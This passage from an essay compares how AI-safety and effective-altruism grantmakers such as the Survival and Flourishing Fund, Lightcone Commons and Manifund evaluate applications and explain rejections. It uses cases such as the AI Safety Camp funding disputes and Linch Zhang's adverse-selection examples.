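| Lab, next $30,000 | Ben | $0 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $120,000 | $60,000 |

Each project gets $90,000. Ana's wish list came to $150,000 and Ben's to $120,000, and sharing made both affordable. This is why Habryka tells evaluators to rank many more projects than their own budgets would cover.

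If Ana and Ben only took turns, Ben would spend everything on the lab, because Ana's money would soon fund the course beyond the level he cared about. The course would get $105,000 and the lab $75,000, and Ben would pay nothing for a course he thought deserved some support. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes this as a general problem in charity, where every donor would like to give last and leave the others to pay for what they all want. An evaluator could still cheat by pretending to dislike a project that others are sure to fund. Mowshowitz thinks people can play honestly and do well, and that the others would easily notice anyone who gamed the system.

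If a newsletter also applied, and Ana rated its first dollar at 2.5 points and Ben rated it at zero, it would get nothing. But less than $10,000 more in Ana's budget would have been enough for her to start funding it. The editor couldn't tell from a bare rejection whether the newsletter had come close to being funded or both evaluators had considered it worthless. Ana's opinion of the newsletter wouldn't fully explain the decision either, which also depended on how much the donors trusted her and what else had applied.

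### What the recommenders write down

An SFF application first goes to about 40 "speculators", who have their own budgets and can make grants quickly. It normally needs one of these early grants to be considered in the main round. A recommender can bring in an application that has no early grant, but must then evaluate it. Recommenders skim everything that reaches them, score their interest in each application from 0 to 4, and claim the ones they want to look into.

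To evaluate a proposal, a recommender has to draw the curve and "write some kind of note", as someone from SFF explained in the comments on Habryka's post. In 2026 the fund added an AI tool that suggests improvements to these notes, using a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful notes from earlier rounds. Recommenders can also ask one another questions about their notes.

The fund therefore has extensive written records of each round. In the 2026 round, SFF required each of the six main-track recommenders to form an opinion on at least 50 of about 200 proposals. This produces at least 300 evaluations, an average of 1.5 per proposal, plus up to 1,200 quick scores. The software also keeps every edit. When a recommender complained of lost work, the fund searched the log and found that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost their endings. It offered to return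 the missing text.

At the end of this process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of most of the grants its donors endorsed, with a general explanation of where the numbers come from. That explanation occasionally helps an applicant. For example, one round ran alongside a round of Lightspeed Grants, which had similar donors and applicants, and SFF took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. An applicant who received little from SFF that year may therefore have done well at Lightspeed.

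### What applicants hear

SFF has used its rankings in at least one kind of rejection. A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* described from memory a message saying that the project was not in the top X% of rejections, so the fund would not give detailed feedback. The commenter found this fairly informative and thought it had taken the fund no extra work, since it ranks applications anyway. The commenter gave up on the project in that form and still thought this was the right decision.

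How much an applicant can learn from such a message depends on the percentage, which the commenter did not remember. If the fund comments on the top half of its rejections, everyone else learns that they were in the bottom half, which is a good reason to rethink. If it comments only on the top 5%, the other 95% get the same message, and an applicant just below the cutoff could easily conclude that their project is hopeless. Still, the rule directs detailed comments to near misses, as Beckstead had imagined doing at the Future Fund, and those applicants have the most use for them.

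SFF also asks recommenders to give some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they have evaluated, according to the person who described the notes. In the same discussion, Habryka recalled that evaluating an application had involved this "at one point", so recommenders may not always have treated it as part of the job. Giving feedback to 50 organisations, at five minutes each, would take a recommender a little over four hours, or 14% of the 30 hours the fund officially asks for.

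Public examples of these comments are scarce, and the clearest one came before any decision. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Terri Clark describes applying in 2026 from a small town in Michigan, without contacts in the field. Clark wanted money for a local server with rules that let an AI refuse unethical requests and let people shut it down. Liron Shapira, a main-track recommender, had publicly offered to check whether applicants' descriptions were clear, and told Clark that the description was too abstract. SFF lets applicants edit their answers after submitting them, so Clark rewrote it before the deadline.

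The comment was useful mainly because it reached Clark while there was still time to make changes. Had it come in a rejection letter, Clark could not have used it until the next annual round. It was a single remark about clarity, so it took little time and did not commit Shapira to an opinion on the project. But Clark received it only because one recommender was generous and Clark happened to see the offer. Clark thinks the fund should provide this kind of feedback regularly.

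Clark had also applied to the Mozilla Foundation, which rejected the project in a message to unsuccessful applicants. Mozilla wrote that more than 1,000 people from 114 countries had applied for ten places, and described what the best applications had in common. Clark used the description to improve the SFF application, and concluded that the rejection was "about math, not merit". That conclusion goes too far, because with a success rate of about 1%, most good applications fail, but so do all the bad ones, and an applicant can't tell from the figures which kind they sent. SFF's message about rank is less friendly and gives no advice, but it includes information about the individual application.

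### How much attention is behind a verdict

Applicants who want a recommender's reasons may find that nobody studied their proposal at length. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a post by a first-time recommender whom others in the discussion call Zach, reports that SFF told recommenders they would need to spend only 30 hours. One task was to spend an hour looking at the top of each of some 150 to 200 applications and scoring it from 0 to 4. This allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, which Zach said was not possible. A software bug also made the task impossible to finish at first, although SFF says that the bug affected only three proposals and that it fixed the bug within a day.

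The remaining 29 hours would allow about 35 minutes for each of the 50 required evaluations if the recommender attended no meetings and read nobody else's notes. In practice people spend longer, and Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that. Although he already knew the process and had evaluated many of the applicants before, he still felt "starved for time" in 2026. More than 200 applications had reached the recommenders, and he could not keep track of them all, even with extensive notes.

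The sums have grown faster than the hours spent evaluating grants. Clark counts twelve recommenders. If each had worked 30 hours, the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round would come to $175,000 per hour of work, about fifteen times the figure for the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round. If each had worked 90 hours, it would still be about five times that figure.

Zach did not read any application in full. The forms are very long, and recommenders often worked from AI summaries instead. A recommender may therefore criticize a proposal as vague when the summary left out the details. The applicant would recognize this mistake at once, but only if they could see the criticism. One commenter, used to US National Institutes of Health applications that can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, though full of nearly identical questions.

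Some recommenders also entered numbers that did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. Zach objected, and the recommender changed the curves for some applicants. A person who thought they might be that recommender later wrote that the numbers had made more sense in context. *SFF is very suboptimal* also describes confusion about matching pledges, where the fund promises money if others give too. Zach expected that several recommenders had left the settings at defaults that might be wrong. An organisation could lose money because of such a setting even if the accompanying note praised its work.

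Zach also thought that recommenders paid too little attention to how long an organisation could keep going on its existing money and whether another funder would cover the gap. Applicants could easily have supplied this information. Nobody at SFF was responsible for following applicants from year to year. Most recommenders were new to the job and lacked information that professional grantmakers had about various organisations.

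Despite all this, Zach thought the resulting grants were moderately good, probably more than half as valuable as those a better system could make with the same budget. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about the process overall. Their accounts suggest that a recommender's comment deserves about as much weight as the opinion of a well-informed person who has spent half an hour on the subject. Such a comment is still useful, but an applicant who didn't know how short the review had been could easily read too much into it.

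### The fund gets to reply

Ethan, who runs SFC, the organisation that operates the fund, replied to Zach's post in the comments. He said that people had chosen the applications' names by hand; Zach had found the names confusing and attributed them to AI. Zach had also written that every recommender evaluates every application, with little division of labour. Ethan replied that recommenders had to skim all of about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but had divided up the deeper work and had to form opinions on only 50. He also said that the fund did interview its users, which Zach had written it apparently did not, and that more interviews would be valuable.

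Zach added a link to the reply at the top of the post, so anyone who reads the criticism now can also find the corrections and see which complaints Ethan did not dispute. SFF applicants have no such chance to correct a recommender's note. By Ethan's account, Zach got some facts wrong even though he knew the fund from the inside and had worked with its software for weeks. Recommenders who spend 35 minutes on an unfamiliar organisation will surely make mistakes too. If a note contains five factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, there is a 23% chance that at least one is wrong, so about 68 of 300 such notes would contain a mistake.

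Other recommenders catch some of these, as Zach did with the $1.7 million limit. They are well placed to notice a strange number or a weak argument, but much less likely to know that a co-founder left in March or that a grant listed as pending has since come through.

The discussion under *SFF is very suboptimal* also showed why an organisation might prefer to receive criticism in private. One commenter wrote that the post had done real damage to the fund's reputation and suggested that a private note might have been better. Another thought the post's existence was to SFF's credit, and could not remember a grantmaker at any other foundation publicly explaining why that foundation was doing a poor job. A fellow recommender endorsed everything Zach had written but held back on one subject, which SFF had suggested not writing about until it had settled its policy in September.

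### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, had helped develop the software behind SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and he changed several things that Zach and Mowshowitz had complained about. The application has four required parts, covering what the applicant is doing, what the money would pay for, who is involved, and logistics. Applicants can keep editing it after submitting. Evaluators do not have to attend meetings or look at every application.

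They also earn 2% of any money that donors direct through their recommendations, so their pay rises with the donors' trust. An evaluator whose note persuades a donor to direct another $100,000 this way earns $2,000, but earns nothing for writing a helpful letter to a rejected applicant. Habryka expects a new evaluator to need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each quarter, so unpaid letters would compete with paid work.

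Habryka strongly encourages evaluators to explain their rankings, though he does not require it, because donors need a basis for trusting them. Evaluators can write about particular organisations or their general views, comment on each other's evaluations, and record debates for donors to watch. Prospective donors can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Habryka suggests that a donor who does not yet trust any evaluator spend about ten hours on this material, rather than the roughly 50 it would take to choose projects directly.

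An evaluator can choose among four standard audiences for a written evaluation:

1. the evaluator alone
2. a chosen set of people
3. all funders and evaluators
4. everyone on the platform except applicants, which adds observers and "direct grantors", who can make quick grants from a donor's money

None of these includes the applicant. An evaluator can presumably still email a comment to the applicant, but the platform does not offer this as a normal way to share an evaluation. A prospective donor who wants to read the evaluations has to speak to Habryka, agree to treat applicants' information as sensitive, and have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round.

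Funders, evaluators and direct grantors have more freedom to share information about the applicant with others. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, they can show an application to outside references and tell the public that someone has applied. Evaluators can also publish their funding order, including how much of each recommendation the round filled. This could help some applicants, because a ranking that included unfunded projects would show their founders roughly how close they had come to being funded, even if nobody wrote to them. But the ranking would be public, and it wouldn't explain the decision.

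### The first round

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. The pledges he listed at the launch totaled just over $24 million. They included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round and published a report on what it funded, but applicants missing from the list of grants can learn from it only that they were unsuccessful.

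Lightcone's staff read each application as it arrives. Several of them rate it from one to five stars, tag its subject and attach a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Evaluators see all of this when they open the application. A commenter asked Habryka whether the staff would check only that applications were clear and complete, or would judge their likely impact before the evaluators did. This matters because evaluators can skip any application, so a project that the staff give two stars may never get another reader.

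Mowshowitz sees the freedom to skip applications as the solution to SFF's overload, and plans by default to skip any outside his main interests. This should give him more time for projects he understands, but it also makes a rejection harder to interpret. At SFF, as Habryka understands the rules, at least one recommender investigates each application in the round. At Lightcone Commons, an applicant may get nothing because several evaluators studied the project and disliked it, or because each of them left it to someone else. The applicant should probably change the plan in the first case, but in the second they might do better to ask an evaluator who knows the subject to look at it.

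A project at Lightcone Commons goes unfunded when none of the evaluators and donors ranks it high enough, so no single person rejects it. Donors and evaluators cannot block each other's grants, and Habryka answers the question of what the platform will fund with "That's not up to us!" He cannot explain the decisions of every evaluator and donor, but the platform could show applicants how many evaluators looked at their application and how many stars the staff gave it, since it already has that information.

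It can also identify which projects came close. Habryka encourages donors to refund part of what a direct grantor spent on projects that almost made the cut, and says the platform has tools to make this easy. An early backer can therefore recover some money from a near miss, but neither the launch post nor the application page says that applicants will be told they came close. The launch post says that most projects will "hear back" when the round ends, but does not mention reasons.

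Applicants have to infer what evaluators want from what gets funded. A reader asked Mowshowitz whether studying successful projects was sensible or whether evaluators would see it as gaming the system, and whether they preferred applications that looked different from the others. Reading one frank evaluation would give an applicant a much better idea of the answer.

### The case for candour behind closed doors

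There are good reasons to let evaluators keep some comments from applicants. Habryka says grant evaluation is often adversarial, because applicants have every incentive to oversell themselves, and he wants to protect donors from "grifters" and confidence games. One commenter on his post had seen people with serious personality problems win grants, and recommended a psychologist's book on recognising manipulation. If an evaluator suspects that a founder is misleading donors, the other donors need to know. Telling the founder exactly what raised the suspicion would mostly help the founder hide it better next time.

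Milder judgements need some privacy too. A former colleague may be willing to say that an applicant misses deadlines only if the applicant won't hear about it. Many evaluators will meet the people they assess at work or at parties, and some run nonprofits that also rely on donations. If applicants received every note about them, evaluators would probably write shorter and kinder notes. Donors would then find it harder to see where two evaluators disagree, which they need to know to choose between them.

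More broadly, Mowshowitz thinks rich people who start giving money away may no longer be able to have normal friendships or honest conversations, because everybody around them wants something. He feared that the same could happen to him and the other evaluators. It has not happened through SFF, and he intends to watch for it at Lightcone Commons. Sending out detailed reasons might make it more likely, since unsuccessful applicants would learn whose minds to change.

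These arguments apply much more to opinions about people than to ordinary facts. An evaluator doesn't need secrecy to write that a project has 14 months of money left or that nobody on the team has run a course before, and the applicant can quickly correct either statement if it is wrong. The evaluator could also keep the note private and ask, "Do you have 14 months of money left?" Asking would improve the evaluation without revealing anything about the ranking. Evaluators can already ask applicants questions, but people rarely check facts they feel sure of.

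Habryka was able to correct his 2019 remark about the EA Hotel and the press only because the hotel's founder had seen it. On Lightcone Commons, the same remark could appear in an evaluation that all the donors read but the founder does not. The other evaluators would probably not question it unless they knew the story. Some might repeat it, and a donor who saw the same concern in three evaluations might mistake it for three independent observations.

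Even with applicants excluded, many people may be able to read an evaluator's notes. The launch post names seven evaluators for the first round and eight donors, some of which are funds with their own staff, and there may also be direct grantors and observers. Habryka expects evaluators to restrict their notes to fewer people as the number of donors grows, or when a note contains something sensitive. An evaluator worried about gossip therefore already has a reason to hold back.

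Mistakes can also affect later rounds, because evaluators will be able to see past comments about an organisation if their writers made them widely visible. This will save time and give the platform some of the memory that Zach found lacking at SFF. But an organisation that reapplies in January may face an objection from October that it has never read and could address only by luck.

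## Manifund: applications and verdicts in public

Applicants and donors on Manifund use the same public page, so applicants can read what donors write about their projects. In its review of 2023, Manifund says it started from the idea that most applications and screening can and should be public. That year it sent just over $2 million to 88 projects, most of it for AI safety. But no one has to explain a refusal. Regrantors usually say why they are funding a project, while an applicant who gets no money may receive a lot of criticism or no comments at all.

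### From proposal to payment

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund. According to its instructions, the applicant signs a grant agreement and sets a funding goal, a minimum and a deadline. Donors and regrantors then pledge money and can question the applicant in the comments. If the pledges reach the minimum in time, and Manifund's staff find the project legal and in line with the charity's mission, the applicant gets the money. Otherwise the donors get their pledges back. When Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023, it promised to make all grant information public, including the names of the regrantor and the recipient.

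The reasons regrantors give on Manifund can be quite specific. One regrantor funded an entire AI safety training course in Australia because it cost only $459 to $596 per participant and because they expected to know the local talent better than other funders do. They also worried that some participants might end up making AI more capable instead of safer. The regrantor disclosed that the organiser had recently invited them to speak at a conference.

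Such explanations also show how much personal contact matters. Two of the grants that Manifund highlighted in its 2023 review went to researchers whom the regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave, had mentored. An applicant with a similar plan whom the regrantors don't know can conclude that having someone vouch for them would help.

### What silence means on a public page

A proposal that misses its minimum expires. The applicant can still see how much people pledged, which can be as informative as a rank band. In January 2024, five donors had offered the training programme AI Safety Camp a total of $7,000 towards a minimum of $28,000, so its organisers knew that they had some support but needed four times as much.

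Silence is much harder to interpret when nobody has pledged anything. A form rejection usually means that someone looked at the application, but a proposal on Manifund can expire without any regrantor opening it. Manifund received 150 proposals through its open call in 2023 and made 54 grants. Regrantors had initiated some of those grants, so at least 96 proposals had no grant by the time of the review. Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated. Its five largest regrantors, with budgets of about $400,000 each, were mostly too busy to look for grants actively.

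A regrantor may like a proposal and still say nothing. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker describes leaving some exciting projects to funders who could judge them more easily. More expert grantmakers later funded them, but until then the applicants could easily have thought Becker wasn't interested.

A project with no money raised may also just be early in its fundraising. In early 2026, the page for Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, showed no money raised with 41 days to go. Manifund's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* says the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations made by 31 March, with up to $90,000 in matching money still available. Another AI Safety Camp appeal puts the remaining amount at up to $50,000, so some donations had probably arrived by then.

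An applicant therefore learns less about the quality of their project from silence on Manifund than from most form rejections. Manifund's advantage is that applicants can see which proposals succeeded, read why, and write to a regrantor by name. Manifund thought its grantees received more feedback than those of some other funders, but admitted that it had done only "slightly better" on feedback than the system it wanted to improve, and that grantmakers and grantees had little contact after a grant.

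### A compliment that its subject corrected

An argument over one of Manifund's first recommendations shows how publishing a funder's reasons can help and harm applicants. In a 2023 newsletter, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen recommended Holly Elmore, who wanted to organise a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI. Chen wrote that she had a stellar track record at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's effective altruism group.

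One reader, a self-described fan of Elmore, objected to the praise. The reader doubted that Chen knew anything about her work at Harvard, and did not accept that launching a GoFundMe fundraising page was much evidence of success. Chen called this a nitpick and said the claim was subjective, based on her application and other things he knew. Someone else found the criticism needlessly aggressive, since the newsletter was obviously meant to show everyone in their best light. The critic replied that readers were also being asked for money.

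Another reader said that hype made them less likely to donate. They did not have time to work out how much Manifund was exaggerating, but would be happier to rely on its descriptions in future if those proved accurate.

Elmore then replied that she was not offended and partly agreed with the critic. She was proud of her work at Rethink Priorities but did not think it had been unusually impactful for its field, and she expected her manager to agree. She had worked on wild animal welfare and had lost confidence that much could be done about it. If Chen had written "stellar track record" in a private note to a few donors, nobody who knew enough about her work to dispute the claim would have seen it.

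Elmore had to make this correction in front of possible donors while raising money. She handled it with good humour, but plenty of applicants would find it painful to have strangers debate how good they had been at their last job. Chen and Becker still funded her from their regranting budgets. The critic expected the campaign mostly to fail, because most advocacy does, but predicted that Chen would still consider the grant reasonable a year later.

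### Three evenings of notes

In August 2024 Manifund tried giving many more people a say in funding through a round called EA Community Choice. People in the effective altruism movement could claim $100 for each of several qualifications, such as volunteering at a conference, and donate it to any project in the round. Manifund then added money from a $100,000 matching pool using quadratic funding, which favours projects with many supporters. In the usual formula, a project's share of the pool depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so ten gifts of $10 count for ten times as much as one gift of $100.

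One couple published notes on nearly every project they assessed, including those they decided not to support. They spent three "date nights" deciding how to give away $600. Each went through the list alone and marked every project yes, no or maybe, and they spent the second half of their time comparing notes. Each could then name standouts among the projects they had agreed to support. A project they both named got $100, and the others got less. They published their comments on the supported projects in a Forum post and their comments on the full list in a spreadsheet, warning that the notes were scrappy and sometimes blunt.

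The couple had some criticism even for the projects they funded. They wanted to know how one group had worked out that more office space could double or triple its output. They liked the founders of a plan to raise donations from people in the insurance industry, but one partner compared the plan's promise to "develop marketing materials" to a CV boasting of proficiency in Microsoft Word. They also disagreed with each other more often than they had expected. One thought a policy proposal was concrete and well thought out, while the other noted that its track record was unclear and it gave no examples of success.

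An applicant can learn from a single sentence like that what to add next time. The couple also explained their general preferences. One partner found the AI proposals less well constructed than the animal welfare ones, with weaker track records. Many funders ask for a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how a project is supposed to achieve its goal. The same partner cared very little about these, because people can write a plausible one for anything. A reader who knew the global health field agreed that such accounts favour the best storytellers. Nobody from the projects the couple criticised seems to have replied in the discussion.

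The low stakes probably made it easier for the couple to be frank. Applicants were unlikely to reorganise a project to win $100, so there was little danger that they would give the criticism too much weight. The couple also mentioned their connections, including one partner's years of unpaid involvement with CEEALAR, the former EA Hotel, which they supported. But the other partner remained anonymous while criticising named applicants.

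### The argument over AI Safety Camp

The best public record of a dispute between an applicant and its funders concerns AI Safety Camp. Since 2018, the camp has brought newcomers together in small teams to work on AI safety projects, and its recent editions have been online and part-time. After FTX collapsed, the camp set aside $255,000 of FTX money in case it had to be returned. Its organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition unpaid.

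AI Safety Camp knew little about why funders had turned it down. According to its funding case for the tenth edition, the same person had evaluated it for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. He had been too busy to say much, but guessed that he had not been very interested in most of the projects or in the part of the camp devoted to preventing "uncontrollable AI", which Ellen ran. An outsider who heard that both funds had declined might have mistaken one person's opinion for two independent ones.

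In January 2024 AI Safety Camp warned that the current edition might be its last. Responding to the AI Safety Camp appeal, the researcher Thomas Kwa put the chance that funders had declined for a good reason at over 30%, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. He then made a start himself:

- Other programmes, particularly MATS, had become more prestigious and would attract the most talented people.
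- Only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later.
- The camp had commissioned its own impact assessment.
- Ellen kept sharing technical writing by someone else that Kwa considered almost certainly crankery, which made Kwa doubt Ellen's ability to recognise good research.

Linsefors replied under the AI Safety Camp appeal that the camp was not trying to be MATS. She said it took people whom MATS had overlooked or who could not stop working to attend it, and that some of them later went on to MATS. She considered papers a poor measure because participants mainly came to learn, and many published only afterwards. She also said that she and Ellen chose projects independently, and that most were Linsefors's. A former participant who had given the camp €5,000 added that it had listed only eight papers in all, so there had hardly been a drop. Kwa edited his original comment to link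 to Linsefors's point about papers.

Habryka then explained why he had recommended against a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He had assessed each project's leads and their teams, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He thought the leads were much weaker than in earlier years. The camp's new format depended more heavily on its leads, so he did not want to rely on its past results. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. He had considered supporting only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

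Ellen thanked him and said this was useful, because until then the organisers could show donors only the brief guess. They now knew that Habryka objected to the project leads, not to the camp's history. They disagreed with him about how selective to be. Linsefors thought the solution to AI alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, so she accepted any project with a reasonable plan and no large risk of harm.

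At least one reader found Kwa's criticism helpful at first, but after seeing the replies no longer thought that the comparison with MATS, the missing papers or Ellen's views mattered much. Someone who had decided against the camp agreed with the €5,000 donor that a project's failure to get funding was only weak evidence against it.

Habryka does not seem to have changed his recommendation, but small donors made the next edition possible. The camp raised $65,500 on Manifund, and Ellen later wrote there that the fundraiser "got us out of a pickle". Chen credited the organisers' appeal, which had used past successes to attract donations from many members of the community. The public argument may also have helped by answering doubts that private donors would otherwise have kept to themselves, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the appeal.

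### A second reason, a year later

The camp was raising money again by the end of 2024. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen published the feedback from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's speculators had given the camp $30,000, but the fund had made it no main grant. The feedback contained two comments, neither with advice on what to improve. One was from "a big believer in this project", and the other was a general explanation that the fund had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tight.

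Chen gave $1,000 and listed his reasons for not giving more. He did not know the camp well, could not understand why other donors were unenthusiastic, disliked the polarisation he associated with campaigns to stop or pause AI, and wondered why Linsefors was leaving. The organisers answered most of these points. Linsefors said she was leaving because she was tired of running the same event. Ellen gave his arguments for slowing down AI and volunteered that he thought the camp's third and fourth editions had been the weakest.

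A commenter, Jason, shared Chen's puzzlement about the other donors but offered $500 anyway. He pointed out that his offer would take effect only if others pledged about 30 times as much, which would help settle the question. Manifund's minimum thus lets donors with doubts make an offer that depends on other people's judgement before they know what that judgement is.

Meanwhile, on LessWrong, Habryka gave a different main reason for not supporting the camp. He objected mostly to Ellen himself, who he thought made confident arguments that did not make sense and had not taken in hours of feedback about them. Habryka said that without this concern he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. He may have changed his mind since January, or he may have left out the more personal reason the first time. Either way, spending the year finding better project leads would not have gained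 the organisers his support.

Ellen replied that Habryka was passing judgement without giving specifics. Linsefors said that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who had got into AI safety through the camp, also thought Ellen's technical arguments were wrong. He told Habryka that the reported complaints from people near the camp gave him "serious pause", and asked for details, which he said might change his decision. He eventually gave $5,500, having concluded that the usual funders had repeatedly been wrong about the camp. The fundraiser brought in $45,115, enough for an edition with 25 projects.

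### The price of openness

The later dispute was hard to have in public because people reused criticism from earlier arguments. Kwa had already cited a post's score of −46 in reader votes as evidence against the writing that Ellen shared. On the camp's tenth-edition page, another commenter advised donors to read an old dispute about a different project of Ellen's. A private rejection would have spared Ellen this, but it would also have given him no chance to defend himself.

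Some applicants nevertheless prefer a public fundraiser. Linsefors wrote that she had left the field for a year because of bad experiences with grant applications, especially the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 decision to pay her colleague's salary but not hers. She still would not write applications. She found crowdfunding very stressful too, but less upsetting.

Nobody knows how many people never post a proposal because they don't want their plans, budget and any criticism to be public. Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme left that choice to applicants. According to Manifund, he gave $1.35 million to 33 projects in the 2024 round and let the others choose whether to seek money on Manifund's public market. Those who accepted got a second chance at funding, but every potential backer knew that Alexander had not funded them directly.

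Public applications for political work can also reveal a campaign's plans to its opponents, and Manifund faces legal limits on funding such work because it is a charity. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* says that recipients must agree not to take part in election campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to lobby for legislation. When Chen recommended Elmore's campaign, Manifund was still working out how much of it the charity could pay for, so Elmore had a separate GoFundMe page.

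Public comments may also be kinder than private ones. On the fundraising page for the camp's eleventh edition, the outsiders who expressed doubts had all given or offered money, and most of the other comments were warm recommendations from former participants. Habryka, one of the field's most active grantmakers, gave a much harsher opinion elsewhere. A donor who read only the fundraising page would have known that some people were unenthusiastic, but not how strongly he objected.

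Being watched mostly helped Becker. He had given to charity before without thinking very hard about it, and he found that not wanting to look dumb in front of his peers made him examine his reasons more carefully. He posted critical comments on several proposals and still thought the comments were helpful. He had also worried that people would treat him differently once he had money to give, but he noticed this only a little. His budget was about $50,000, though, so few people had much to gain from flattering him.

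### More regranting and fewer open applications

Manifund has continued to publish its grants. *Regranting in 2026* links to a dashboard of every regrant and reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund claimed to provide more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. This is easy to believe, since Coefficient Giving's recent descriptions are less detailed, but the claim applies only to funded projects.

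For those projects, a public reason can be worth more than the grant. Manifund thinks that early comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* (2026) gives another example. Neel Nanda, a regrantor, paid $8,000 towards Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research, and Chen mentioned it on the Forum. Coefficient saw the post and funded the rest.

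Manifund now also invites people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to become regrantors with their own money, which should increase the number of donors who publish their reasons. But it plans to rely less on unprompted applications. It is considering paid or unpaid scouts, referrals, and a database of everyone in AI safety that language models would search for people who ought to apply. These methods could find good projects whose founders would never have thought to ask for funding, as Becker did when he persuaded three people to seek it. Anyone the search misses can still post a proposal, but regrantors who already have recommended projects to consider will have even less reason to read it.

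## Rejections that other funders cannot see

On Manifund, a donor with doubts about a project can read what other donors thought of it. Elsewhere, usually only the applicant and the funder know about a rejection. A donor who hears of a promising but unfunded project often can't tell whether the established funders found something wrong with it or never looked at it.

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch Zhang (2023) welcomed the arrival of new grantmakers and of rich donors who wanted to choose projects themselves, partly because several funders can draw on more contacts and points of view. But he warned that if a fairly well-known project had no funding, there was a decent chance that the Long-Term Future Fund or another grantmaker had already assessed and rejected it. A project that a donor had heard about through very private contacts was less likely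 to have applied anywhere.

Adverse selection affects more than grants. *I refuse to join any club that would have me* argues that any opportunity still open is probably worse than it looks, though it may still be worth taking. Stein-Perlman points out that if other funders could have funded a project, a grantmaker's decision matters only when none of them wanted to.

### What private checks turned up

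Zhang described nine cases, most from his own work at the Long-Term Future Fund. He switched details around and sometimes merged cases to protect the applicants. Many of the projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, but he named none of these funders and mostly did not say which projects they funded.

In one case, an academic wanted money for promising research in a field that none of the fund's managers knew, and presented it as a new line of research. Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that people in that subfield commonly did this kind of work. The fund declined the application. Another donor would have had no reason to doubt that the research was new, and might not have looked for a scientist to ask. Zhang later explained that he saw the misdescription as a problem of character, not competence. But he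 doesn't mention asking the academic what was supposed to be new about the work, and a scientist from a neighbouring field could have missed it.

Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but the fund had paid them for research before and received no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. More often, a previous grantee had produced work that the managers considered mediocre, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason on his list. A new donor could read that work if it was published and disagree with the managers about it, but would probably never find out about a project that had produced nothing unless the fund or the applicant mentioned it.

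After a colleague reported rumours about an applicant's conduct, Zhang investigated and found enough problems that he was not comfortable recommending a grant. His examples of such problems include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to other people at work.

In another case, Zhang noticed a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history and wanted to look into them. He soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant and, as far as he could tell, had not made the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his concerns had come true. The faster grantmaker may just have been lucky, but if everyone had waited for Zhang, or had heard about his worries and stayed away, the applicant would have lost the grant without good reason.

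Later donors could have avoided their clearest mistakes simply by asking the fund. Several told another fund manager that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could do so faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects, and the manager doubted that others would have met its bar.

Zhang picked cases that were interesting or showed how a grant could go badly wrong, but he wrote that the managers rejected most applications because they did not expect the results to justify the cost. A donor who reads his list and assumes that every unfunded applicant has something to hide will therefore be wrong about most of them.

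### Why the fund did not publish its findings

Zhang thought that publishing reasons like these would often be unwise, impractical or unethical. Some of the information was private, and the fund was not free to share it. Criticising unsuccessful applicants by name would be "punching down" and would probably make people angry. Applying would also put people's reputations at risk, which could discourage good applicants. Writing up the reasons for a specific rejection also takes time.

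Explaining a rejection takes much longer when the reason is an accusation. A grantmaker who is 70% sure that an applicant faked data has a strong reason to withhold a grant, but should not announce the suspicion. Announcing it would require evidence strong enough to withstand the applicant's reply, and the grantmaker might have to ask a frightened witness to speak publicly. The fund can turn down the application without doing any of this.

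Dawn Drescher co-founded AI Safety Impact Markets, a platform for evaluating projects in public. Drescher doubted that open criticism would put many people off. Most of those Drescher had talked to were eager for comments on their plans, because rejections so rarely included any. People who discuss their plans with the founder of such a platform are probably less shy than most. Drescher also noticed that publishing some reasons would help the applicant. If a fund announced that it had turned down a project because it couldn't find an expert to assess it, other donors would stop assuming that something was wrong with the project. Drescher had heard of funders reasoning that a project in the Long-Term Future Fund's area must have a flaw if the fund had not paid for it.

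A commenter called Yellow objected to several people's suggestion that grantmakers share their findings privately. Yellow thought that most of Zhang's reasons against publishing also applied to private sharing. A criticism that is too unfair or subjective to publish is still unfair or subjective when funders share it with each other, and the applicant has even less chance to answer it. After going through the examples, Yellow concluded that the fund should nearly always either make a public statement, as with proven plagiarism, or drop the matter and let other funders judge for themselves.

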